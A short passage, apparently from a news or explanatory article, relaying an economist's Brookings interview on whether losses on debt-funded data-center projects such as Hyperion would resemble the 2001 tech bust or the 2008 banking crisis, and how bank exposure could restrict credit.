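Who bears the losses would affect how long the slump lasted. In the Brookings interview, as 许 reports it, Van Nieuwerburgh asked whether a downturn would resemble 2001, when technology shares collapsed but banks remained sound, or 2008, when bank losses cut off credit across the economy. He sees one important difference from 2008, which is that most projects like Hyperion fund long-lived assets with long-term debt, so they don't have to keep renewing short-term loans. But banks hold about half of the $1.4 trillion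 of debt he has counted, and they also lend to private credit funds. If losses forced banks to cut lending, even developers with reliable tenants could have trouble financing their next sites.
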